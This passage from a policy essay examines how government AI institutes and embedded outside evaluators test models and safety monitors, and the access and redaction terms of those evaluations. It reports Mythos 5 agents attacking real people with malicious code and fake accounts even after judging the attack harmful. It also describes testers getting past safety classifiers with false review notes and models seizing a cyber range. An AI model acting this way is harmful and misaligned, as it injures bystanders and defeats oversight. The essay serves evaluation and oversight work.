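Nonprofits can test a developer's internal monitors only on the developer's terms, and universities need someone to pay for the models. Government safety institutes have more money and authority, so they could avoid some of these problems. So far they have mostly tested what models can do, and only occasionally whether a safety method works.

### What a state body can do

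A government can keep a test secret for longer than most grants last. The speech tests that NIST ran from the 1980s depended on this, because NIST could hold back recordings for later years. A university laboratory with a three-year contract has less reason to keep the answers secret after the contract ends.

A government evaluator can also use classified information. Knowing what hostile groups have tried, for example, would help in designing a test for a monitor meant to catch weapons research. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. However, he is promoting a bill that would require such reviews, and some university-affiliated research centres do have cleared staff. Clearance would matter much less for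 judging whether an interpretability tool has found a real mechanism in a public model.

Rival companies will sometimes show a government what they wouldn't show each other, so an institute may be able to run the same test on several companies' unreleased models. An institute also doesn't need to sell its services, so its staff have less reason to please Anthropic than evaluators at Accenture, which has Anthropic as a client.

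A legislature can give a public body the right to demand access to a model. Most haven't, and neither the British nor the American institute has this power.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 and is a directorate of the government's science and technology department. According to its website, AISI studies what advanced AI can do and how it affects people, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Its annual budget is roughly $80 million, about eight times the American centre's $10 million. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, which makes it larger than METR.

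AISI tests many models before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model without new legislation. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting good technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. A funder who wanted two teams to test the same claim could have both use Inspect, which would remove one source of accidental differences between their tests.

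AISI's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026. The White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

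The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the newspaper reports of the request and of its reversal. De Zoete had already told the committee about the missing Anthropic model by the time the request was reported, so the gap was probably longer for at least one company. AISI lost access because of a decision in the US, where it has no standing, and nobody had accused it of poor work.

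### The American centre

The American institute started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but CAISI is still the more familiar name. It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, so it could draw on NIST's long experience with shared tests.

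The US centre for AI safety is in poor condition in late 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) describes a tiny unit with $10 million a year and no permanent leader. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

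Like AISI, the centre depends on voluntary access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. A June 2026 executive order asked for a framework under which developers could give the government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and ruled out a mandatory licence. The administration finalised the framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

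Congress could make the centre more secure by putting it into law and authorising funding. In June a House committee advanced a bill to do this, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the proposed sum as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, which would be ten times the centre's present budget and somewhat more than AISI's. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January. The extra money wouldn't by itself bring back the people who left.

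### The European office and the international network

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The office may evaluate such a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough to show it. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

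This could extend to safety research. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. If a developer relies on a monitor to do that, the office has a reason to ask whether the monitor works. But the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is less useful for claims about unreleased models. The power is also too new to tell how firmly the office will use it.

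Public institutes in about ten countries and the EU cooperate through NAAIMES, the network that published the guide for outside evaluators. Its members have run joint tests since November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A 2025 exercise covered AI agents. The American and British institutes also published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

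A developer's score usually comes from one team's set-up, so it is valuable for another team to repeat even an ordinary test. A second institute could also test a safety method by running it on the same models and checking whether it gets the same result.

### How good AISI is at testing models

AISI's cyber tests show that a government team can build a demanding evaluation. The newest, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. AISI didn't plant a way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and has to take administrative control of the research section.

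GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

AISI also published the weaknesses of its test. It had disabled the models' safeguards, no people or AI systems were defending the network, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A fault in the network's router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones first.

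According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable in the sense that the models could have done better with a bigger budget or better tools. But the missing defenders and the router fault made the task easier, so the results aren't a floor for their performance against a well-defended company. Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

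The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Keeping a test secret prevents performers from tuning their systems to it, but the test can still become too easy. An institute that holds a test for years will have to keep adding harder material.

Government evaluators make mistakes too. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. An institute that stores hundreds of deliberately flawed models would need at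 least as much care.

### Testing a model and judging a method

The Zero Energy result is about two models whose safeguards AISI had turned off, so it doesn't show whether any safety method works. With a small change, AISI could use the same network to test a claim about oversight. If a developer says its monitor catches AI agents that attack a network, AISI could run the monitor on records of successful attacks mixed with records of ordinary administrative work, and count how many of each it flags.

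A monitor that catches only 90 percent of attacks would flag all of 30 attacks about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰), so if the monitor flagged all 30, that would be fairly good evidence of a higher rate. The evidence would be weaker if the 30 attacks all came from the same network and used much the same route. AISI would also have to report how many ordinary sessions the monitor flagged.

In the most serious behaviour in AISI's August incident, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a person to approve it. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged this behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI has the records, so the two organisations could test this claim. AISI could mix the records, unlabelled, with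 those of harmless sessions, have Anthropic's monitor check the whole set, and score the results itself, so that the answer wouldn't depend on Anthropic's word.

AISI instead investigated why the model had carried out the attack. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether the next step would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. It sometimes agreed that the attack would be harmful and went ahead anyway. Its mistaken justifications always favoured the conclusion that the targets were simulated.

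This study of a model's behaviour is also evidence against a simple safety method, telling an agent that its actions affect real people. It covers only one kind of situation, in which something had already gone wrong once, so warnings may work better earlier in a task or with other models.

The clearest case of institutes testing a safety method is their work on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, automatic filters that screen what users ask its models and what the models answer. Anthropic let AISI and CAISI attack these filters over many months. In September 2025, it reported that the institutes had found several ways past the filters, including one that led Anthropic to restructure them. In one attack, the testers inserted false notes claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its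 safeguards against biological misuse.

These tests had several features of a good evaluation. The testers were outsiders with unusually good access, and one successful attack was enough to refute a claim that the filters could not be beaten. But nobody had set a pass mark beforehand, and the developers used the findings to improve their filters, so the institutes acted more as helpful critics than as judges. The public also learned the results mainly from the companies.

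AISI's sandbagging exercise is the closest the institute has come to a full test of detection methods, with planted behaviour, a blind team and a referee. AISI designed it as research on which methods work, and no performer's funding depended on the outcome.

AISI told Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, in a letter of 29 November 2026 that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This overall assessment seems right, given how few methods have passed an independent test, but a funder deciding between two interpretability teams would need an assessment of each.

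### Who judges the Alignment Project

AISI also pays for safety research. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with about £15 million, and the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The contributors include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as governments and charities. In the first round, AISI announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

An expert board advises on the work, but the published arrangements mainly cover choosing and supporting projects, and don't create a separate team to test the results. AISI therefore has some of the same conflict of interest as an ARPA programme manager. It picked the projects, it wants the field to make progress, and a run of failures would reflect badly on its choices. Some of the fund's corporate contributors would also benefit from evidence that alignment is going well.

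Much of the research doesn't need an evaluation team yet. The project supports work in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where other specialists can check a proof. Expensive tests also make little sense for small exploratory grants. Even if the first round had used the entire £27 million, the average grant would have been £450,000. A quarter of that, IARPA's usual share for testing, would buy very little on its own.

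Pooling the money would make more sense. A quarter of the whole fund is £6.75 million, enough to run shared tests for the projects that eventually claim to have a working detector or monitor. AISI could ask another country's institute to run those tests, since AISI's own staff would know many of the researchers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that AISI shouldn't become a research funder, because funding would overstretch its technical staff. They propose that it work with ARIA, Britain's counterpart to DARPA, on areas such as verifying AI systems, and help set the research priorities. If AISI did the testing, this arrangement could also separate the funder from the evaluator. The two bodies wouldn't be fully independent of each other, since the same department sponsors both and AISI would have helped choose what to study.

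### DARPA's quantum test as a model

DARPA faces a similar problem with companies that build quantum computers. These machines use the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations that would take ordinary computers too long. Several companies say they will have a useful one within years, but few outsiders can check these claims, and the companies don't want rivals to see their designs.

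DARPA announced its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to find out whether any approach can reach "utility scale" by 2033. A machine is at utility scale when its calculations are worth more than it costs. The company makes the claim and a government-led team of experts tries to find what is wrong with it, in three stages:

- In Stage A, which lasts about six months, the company describes a complete machine and explains why it could plausibly work.
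- In Stage B, which takes about a year, the company sets out its research plan, including the risks and how it would reduce them, and the team examines the plan in detail.
- In Stage C, the team checks whether the company can build the machine as designed and run it as intended, which includes testing hardware.

Nearly 20 companies entered the first stage in 2025, and in November DARPA announced that 11 had moved to the second. The companies are measured against the standard, so all or none of them could pass.

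The stages limit the cost of checking, because a weak claim can fail on paper before anyone pays for a laboratory test. The possible payments rise with each stage, from about $1 million to about $15 million and then up to $300 million, so a company has a strong reason to open its records. AISI can offer a developer useful criticism and some credibility, but no incentive on that scale.

A similar process for an oversight claim could begin with a written account of what the monitor should catch and how the developer would know if it failed. The institute would then examine the developer's test data and look for harms it had missed. Only developers that passed both stages would face a blind test inside their systems, which takes the most access and staff.

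The comparison with DARPA's program is weakest at the final stage. A utility-scale quantum computer will give useful answers that people can often check. A monitor that finds no sabotage doesn't produce a result like that, so the last part of an oversight test would need staged cases of sabotage. DARPA's goal also stays fixed for years, whereas a developer's monitor may be watching a new model by the time the institute finishes its test.

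### When the American institute authorised a company

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that the two would develop the tests together, in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then have its model tested once and, if it wished, share the results with safety institutes around the world.

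In its announcement, Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive and still wouldn't meet demand. CAISI's later troubles make this argument look stronger. A company can hire quickly, and an institute with $10 million a year can't test every model smaller developers might submit.

But the arrangement had two serious weaknesses. Scale AI's customers included the kind of company whose models it would test, and in June 2025 Meta, one of the largest developers, bought 49 percent of it and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. The authorisation was already awkward in February and would have looked much worse by summer. Any official authorisation should lapse automatically when the evaluator's ownership changes.

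Letting developers decide whether to share the results could also hide failures, much as a drug company can publish only the trials that went well. If 20 developers took the test and only the eight with good scores shared them, the institute would get an accurate score for each of the eight but a misleading picture of the industry. The agreement would have been safer if the institute had received every result, even if it kept some confidential.

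### The limits, and some replies

The biggest objection to relying on an institute is that developers can refuse to work with it. A law would help, though probably more with testing models than with judging methods. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Thirty days is enough for an evaluator to run a ready-made test, but probably not to train a set of flawed models, rehearse, and run a blind test of a new monitor.

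For much safety research, an institute doesn't need a developer's newest model. It can plant flaws in open models, which anyone can download. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If a detector fails to find planted flaws in open models, there is little reason to expect it to work on closed ones. No company can block such a test, but testing claims about a developer's own monitors or training would still require that developer's cooperation.

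Political control is harder to avoid. In the United States, critics quoted by the Associated Press (AP) worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre would still be no use as an evaluator if it couldn't publish unfavourable findings.

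Britain's institute has a milder version of the problem. Burnham asked AISI to publish its November letter, read parts of it to a parliamentary committee and used it to support the international agreement he wants at the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. He has also offered other countries AISI's expertise (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). In the passage he read out, AISI calls it "highly uncertain" how far AI will speed up its own development (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), so it doesn't seem to have exaggerated to please him. But opponents of his agreement will find it easier to dismiss evidence he presents as part of his campaign. Laws that fix a director's term and set a publication date for each result would protect an institute better than a minister's good intentions.

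Governments also want their AI industries to grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should help British testing firms win business. That might be good policy, but an institute that promotes those firms would be badly placed to judge the quality of their tests.

Lower pay makes hiring harder for government institutes, but AISI has still recruited skilled people, probably because the access and the purpose of the work make up for some of the difference in salary. It may lose them to developers after a few years, so an evaluation that lasts longer than that can't depend on what two or three people remember. A written protocol and a logged answer key would let a new team take over.

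Some secrecy is justified, since a published answer key is useless and a detailed attack on a company's safeguards could help criminals. CAISI withholds much more than that. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that decisions of immense public consequence aren't being explained in public. In the same story, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. For safety research, a fairly clear answer is that an institute could measure how reliable those private evaluators and their tools are.

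### An evaluation service for safety research

No institute yet runs a permanent service that tests safety methods for any funder of those methods. An institute could start one with two kinds of method, detectors for planted flaws and monitors for AI agents, because evaluators already know how to test both. Funders would include the test in their grant terms, and developers could submit methods voluntarily. Every submission would start with a dated claim and a pass mark, and the institute would announce in advance when it would publish the score. A team could withdraw before the test but not after seeing the result.

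To test detectors, the institute would train new models for each round and run the submitted software on a locked server, as NIST did in TrojAI. It could pay university groups or rival developers to plant the flaws, as long as its own staff chose the models and kept the answer key. To test monitors, it could build a library of staged and real attack records from tests such as Zero Energy, mixed with ordinary sessions. It would have to keep renewing the library, since this year's new attacks will be in next year's training data.

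If a round of 200 models cost $1 million (an invented figure), two rounds a year would cost $2 million, about 2.5 percent of AISI's budget and a fifth of CAISI's. Staff, computers and security would cost extra, perhaps more than the models, so CAISI couldn't realistically run the service without the money in Obernolte's bill. AISI probably could, especially if other members of the network paid for part of it.

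The people who score methods should not also award research grants. AISI could put the two jobs in separate teams with separate managers, but both would still report to the same director. It would be better for institutes to judge each other's projects. Canada's or Japan's institute could test what the Alignment Project produces, and AISI could test what they fund. Their joint exercises have already given them some practice in using a common method.

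A high score on planted flaws wouldn't show that a detector finds natural ones, and the institute should say so next to the score. The service also couldn't test methods that no one can yet turn into software, which include a lot of early interpretability work. A small pilot could show whether the idea is worth expanding. AISI might take the first five Alignment Project teams that claim to have a working tool, ask another institute to test the tools on models built for the purpose, and publish all five results.

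## Access and the right to publish

If a team in an ARPA programme refuses to hand over its software for testing, the programme manager can stop paying it. The evaluators rarely have to negotiate, because the agency puts the terms in the teams' contracts. An evaluator inside an AI company has no such backing. METR works at OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies allow it, and either could end the arrangement, or never offer another, if it disliked a report.

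ARPA evaluators also have less need to publish than evaluators of AI companies. NIST couldn't publish its detailed results on the TRANSTAC translators, but DARPA was paying for the tests and could act on them. A report on an AI company works mostly by persuading regulators, customers and journalists, who see only the public version. A company with the right to redact that version can therefore take away much of the evaluator's influence without disputing any findings.

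Before work starts, the developer and the evaluators need to agree in writing on which systems and models the evaluation covers, whom the evaluators can interview, who approves the evaluators, what the developer can remove from the report, when the report comes out, and who settles disputes. The evaluators' bargaining position is probably strongest at that point, because once a company has announced an independent assessment, it already has some of the good publicity it wanted.

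### The agreements made in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems, and to give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic set up three tiers of access, and in October it gave six METR staff employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

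METR had already worked inside both companies under earlier terms. The table compares those two arrangements with the two November agreements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring of AI agents | How much AI speeds up research | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
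| Length | 21 July to 11 August | 12 August to 29 October | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, approved staff |
| What the developer can remove | Sensitive information, from a report that was only a broad summary | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
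| Can the evaluator say that redactions mattered? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts OpenAI was using with evaluators a year earlier. Evaluators could publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it in writing. Confidential information included anything an evaluator learned from an unreleased model, as well as the terms of the contract itself. An evaluator who signed such a contract might not have been able to tell readers why a result was missing.

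In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a full 61-page report and published a short summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two groups couldn't disclose what it had removed, though they told CNA they expected more openness in future. By November, Apollo Research and Transluce had won the right to explain the limits they worked under. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal.

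### What the evaluator can see

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains why outsiders need to see more than a finished model. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. The Hugging Face attack came from that period, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs. Outsiders can't learn about these procedures by sending the model questions.

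Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning results that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. According to UA.News, this access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to do so just because the information looks bad.

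METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can sample its checkpoints and read its monitoring records. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal, as Mother Jones pointed out.

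Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's team can read the raw chains of thought of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can also review selected tests, a large number of transcripts and OpenAI's safety cases, and run some of its own tests. It can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

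Every evaluator should ask for that last term, because it places almost no burden on the developer and makes an unreasonable refusal embarrassing. It doesn't fully solve the problem of selection, though. If OpenAI had 40 alignment tests and showed Transluce only the best ten, an accurate verdict on those ten would be too favorable if applied to the other 30. Transluce could avoid this by asking for a list of all the tests and choosing some at random.

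Too little time limits what an evaluator sees as much as too little permission does. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, giving them six days in total to investigate an attack that involved about 700 AI agents.

### Whom the evaluator can talk to

Employees can point out questions that an evaluator relying on documents may not think to ask. For this reason, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the limits on interviews. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none could read its internal Slack messages.

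Suppose 100 people work on training a model and five of them know about a serious problem. Evaluators who interview ten people chosen at random have about a 42 percent chance of meeting at least one of the five. With 30 interviews, the chance rises to about 84 percent. If the company picks the ten, the chance depends on whom it picks.

OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

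Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in what the agreement calls an attestation. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's logs. If it found one, it wouldn't need OpenAI's confirmation, although OpenAI could still ask for redactions. If the logs no longer existed, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.

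There are good reasons for a rule like this, since employees misremember things and a company shouldn't have to answer publicly for every informal remark. But asking for an attestation reveals to OpenAI that somebody raised the subject, and if the list of approved staff is short, it may be easy to guess who. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking for confirmation of many routine facts at once.

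### Who approves the evaluators

OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since companies fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. During the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and the researchers used devices that never left the building.

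A company could use the screening to keep out a known critic, or the one person who would recognise a faulty test. ARPA performers don't choose their judges. A developer that insists on a veto could at least give its reasons in writing within a fixed time, and the evaluator could report how many people the developer rejected. Transluce's agreement doesn't appear to include either requirement, but Transluce has promised to describe the conditions it worked under.

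### What the evaluator can publish, and when

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on its other three claims about subversion. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, since damaging evidence inside an AI company is usually also confidential. If Apollo found that a reward in the training code had taught a model to hide its errors, OpenAI could fairly call the code intellectual property. Apollo could still publish the conclusion, but readers couldn't check it against the code.

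Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If an internal model behaved much worse than the released ones, the report would describe only the better-behaved models. Transluce can say when OpenAI's redactions have affected its conclusions, but it isn't clear how much it could say about an internal model.

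The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. This makes the arrangement a little more like an ARPA programme, because people with authority over OpenAI will see all the findings. But an ARPA programme manager must make a decision at every milestone, and Transluce's terms don't require the committee to make any decision.

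None of the published terms sets a firm deadline for publishing a report, although OpenAI's protocols cover publication and disclosure periods. The time to publication has varied a lot. METR published its study of Anthropic a week after finishing it on 29 October, while the public summary of its work with Redwood came out on 22 October, 72 days after that pilot ended. Waiting can be sensible when a report describes weaknesses that an AI agent could exploit before the company fixes them. Without a deadline, though, a company can delay a report until it has replaced the model.

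A contract could give the developer 30 days to request redactions, with a longer delay only for weaknesses it hasn't fixed. It could also make redactions expire. One of OpenAI's 2025 excerpts lifted most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. A shorter period might be enough for much of what evaluators see, because models go out of date quickly.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the board committee. It can also go directly to the committee if that doesn't work. This is better than leaving the decision to the employee who asked for the redaction, but only people from OpenAI or the foundation that controls it can overrule OpenAI. The parties could instead name an outside arbiter, perhaps a lawyer with a technical adviser, to read the disputed passage in private.

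### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's November report, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, is the best evidence so far of how a redaction right works in practice. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether the redactions mattered to those conclusions. The redactions did matter, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

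METR explained the consequences in a statement that accompanied the report, and uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces the statement in German. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden, so METR included a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal for questions this serious.

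That uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem. Because the hidden evidence was unclear, a different team might have reached a different conclusion from METR's, and nobody outside can find out. Zvi noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning things that might stop AI from speeding up research any further. METR reported that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, which is one of its most alarming findings, and readers can't check it. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speed-up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

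Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat printed in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off and said the company was still weighing the costs and benefits.

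McCandlish's argument is convincing for technical details, such as which change in training produced a gain, but less so for the size of the speed-up, since a more precise number wouldn't obviously help a rival copy the methods behind it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to control what came out, although nothing suggests it hid a finding for that purpose. METR did publish a conclusion that embarrassed the company, and METR's review in May had been unfavourable too.

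Anthropic could have shown the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator, such as AISI, and let it publish a short statement on whether it agreed with METR. That would have made the public less dependent on one team's judgement without revealing anything useful to competitors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was finalising its contracts with outside assessors, it dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

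Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a post reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

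OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it tolerated good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the full statement, which also repeated OpenAI's commitment to embedding outside assessors.

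Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence and the former employees may not know everything OpenAI found. Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened. METR is one of the four assessors, although with a narrower scope than it wanted.

The dismissals could still make evaluations worse. An employee who has read these accounts, true or not, may decide it's safer to tell evaluators as little as possible. The evaluators would probably never notice, because a cautious employee sounds much like one who has nothing to report. A contract could reduce the risk by listing what staff can share with evaluators, promising that nobody will lose their job for sharing it, and requiring the company to tell the evaluators if it dismisses someone who has taken part.

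### Objections to the agreements

Most critics of OpenAI's agreements compare them with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Von Arx asked people to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no Slack. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has fallen short, but is glad it chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to choose any. OpenAI was under some pressure, though, because it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It said its agreements also support those commitments, according to ITPro.

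Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company have the final say on what outsiders investigate or set different terms for each assessor. The objection to the company having the final say is hard to rebut. Different terms are easier to defend, because a team that studies training needs different records from one that reviews finished tests.

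OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that what it learns should help establish good practice. Narrow access can be acceptable, since ARPA evaluators also test narrow claims and a clear answer to one question can be worth more than a general impression of a company. But it is a serious weakness when the aim is to find problems nobody has thought of, which was a large part of the case for embedding evaluators after the Hugging Face attack.

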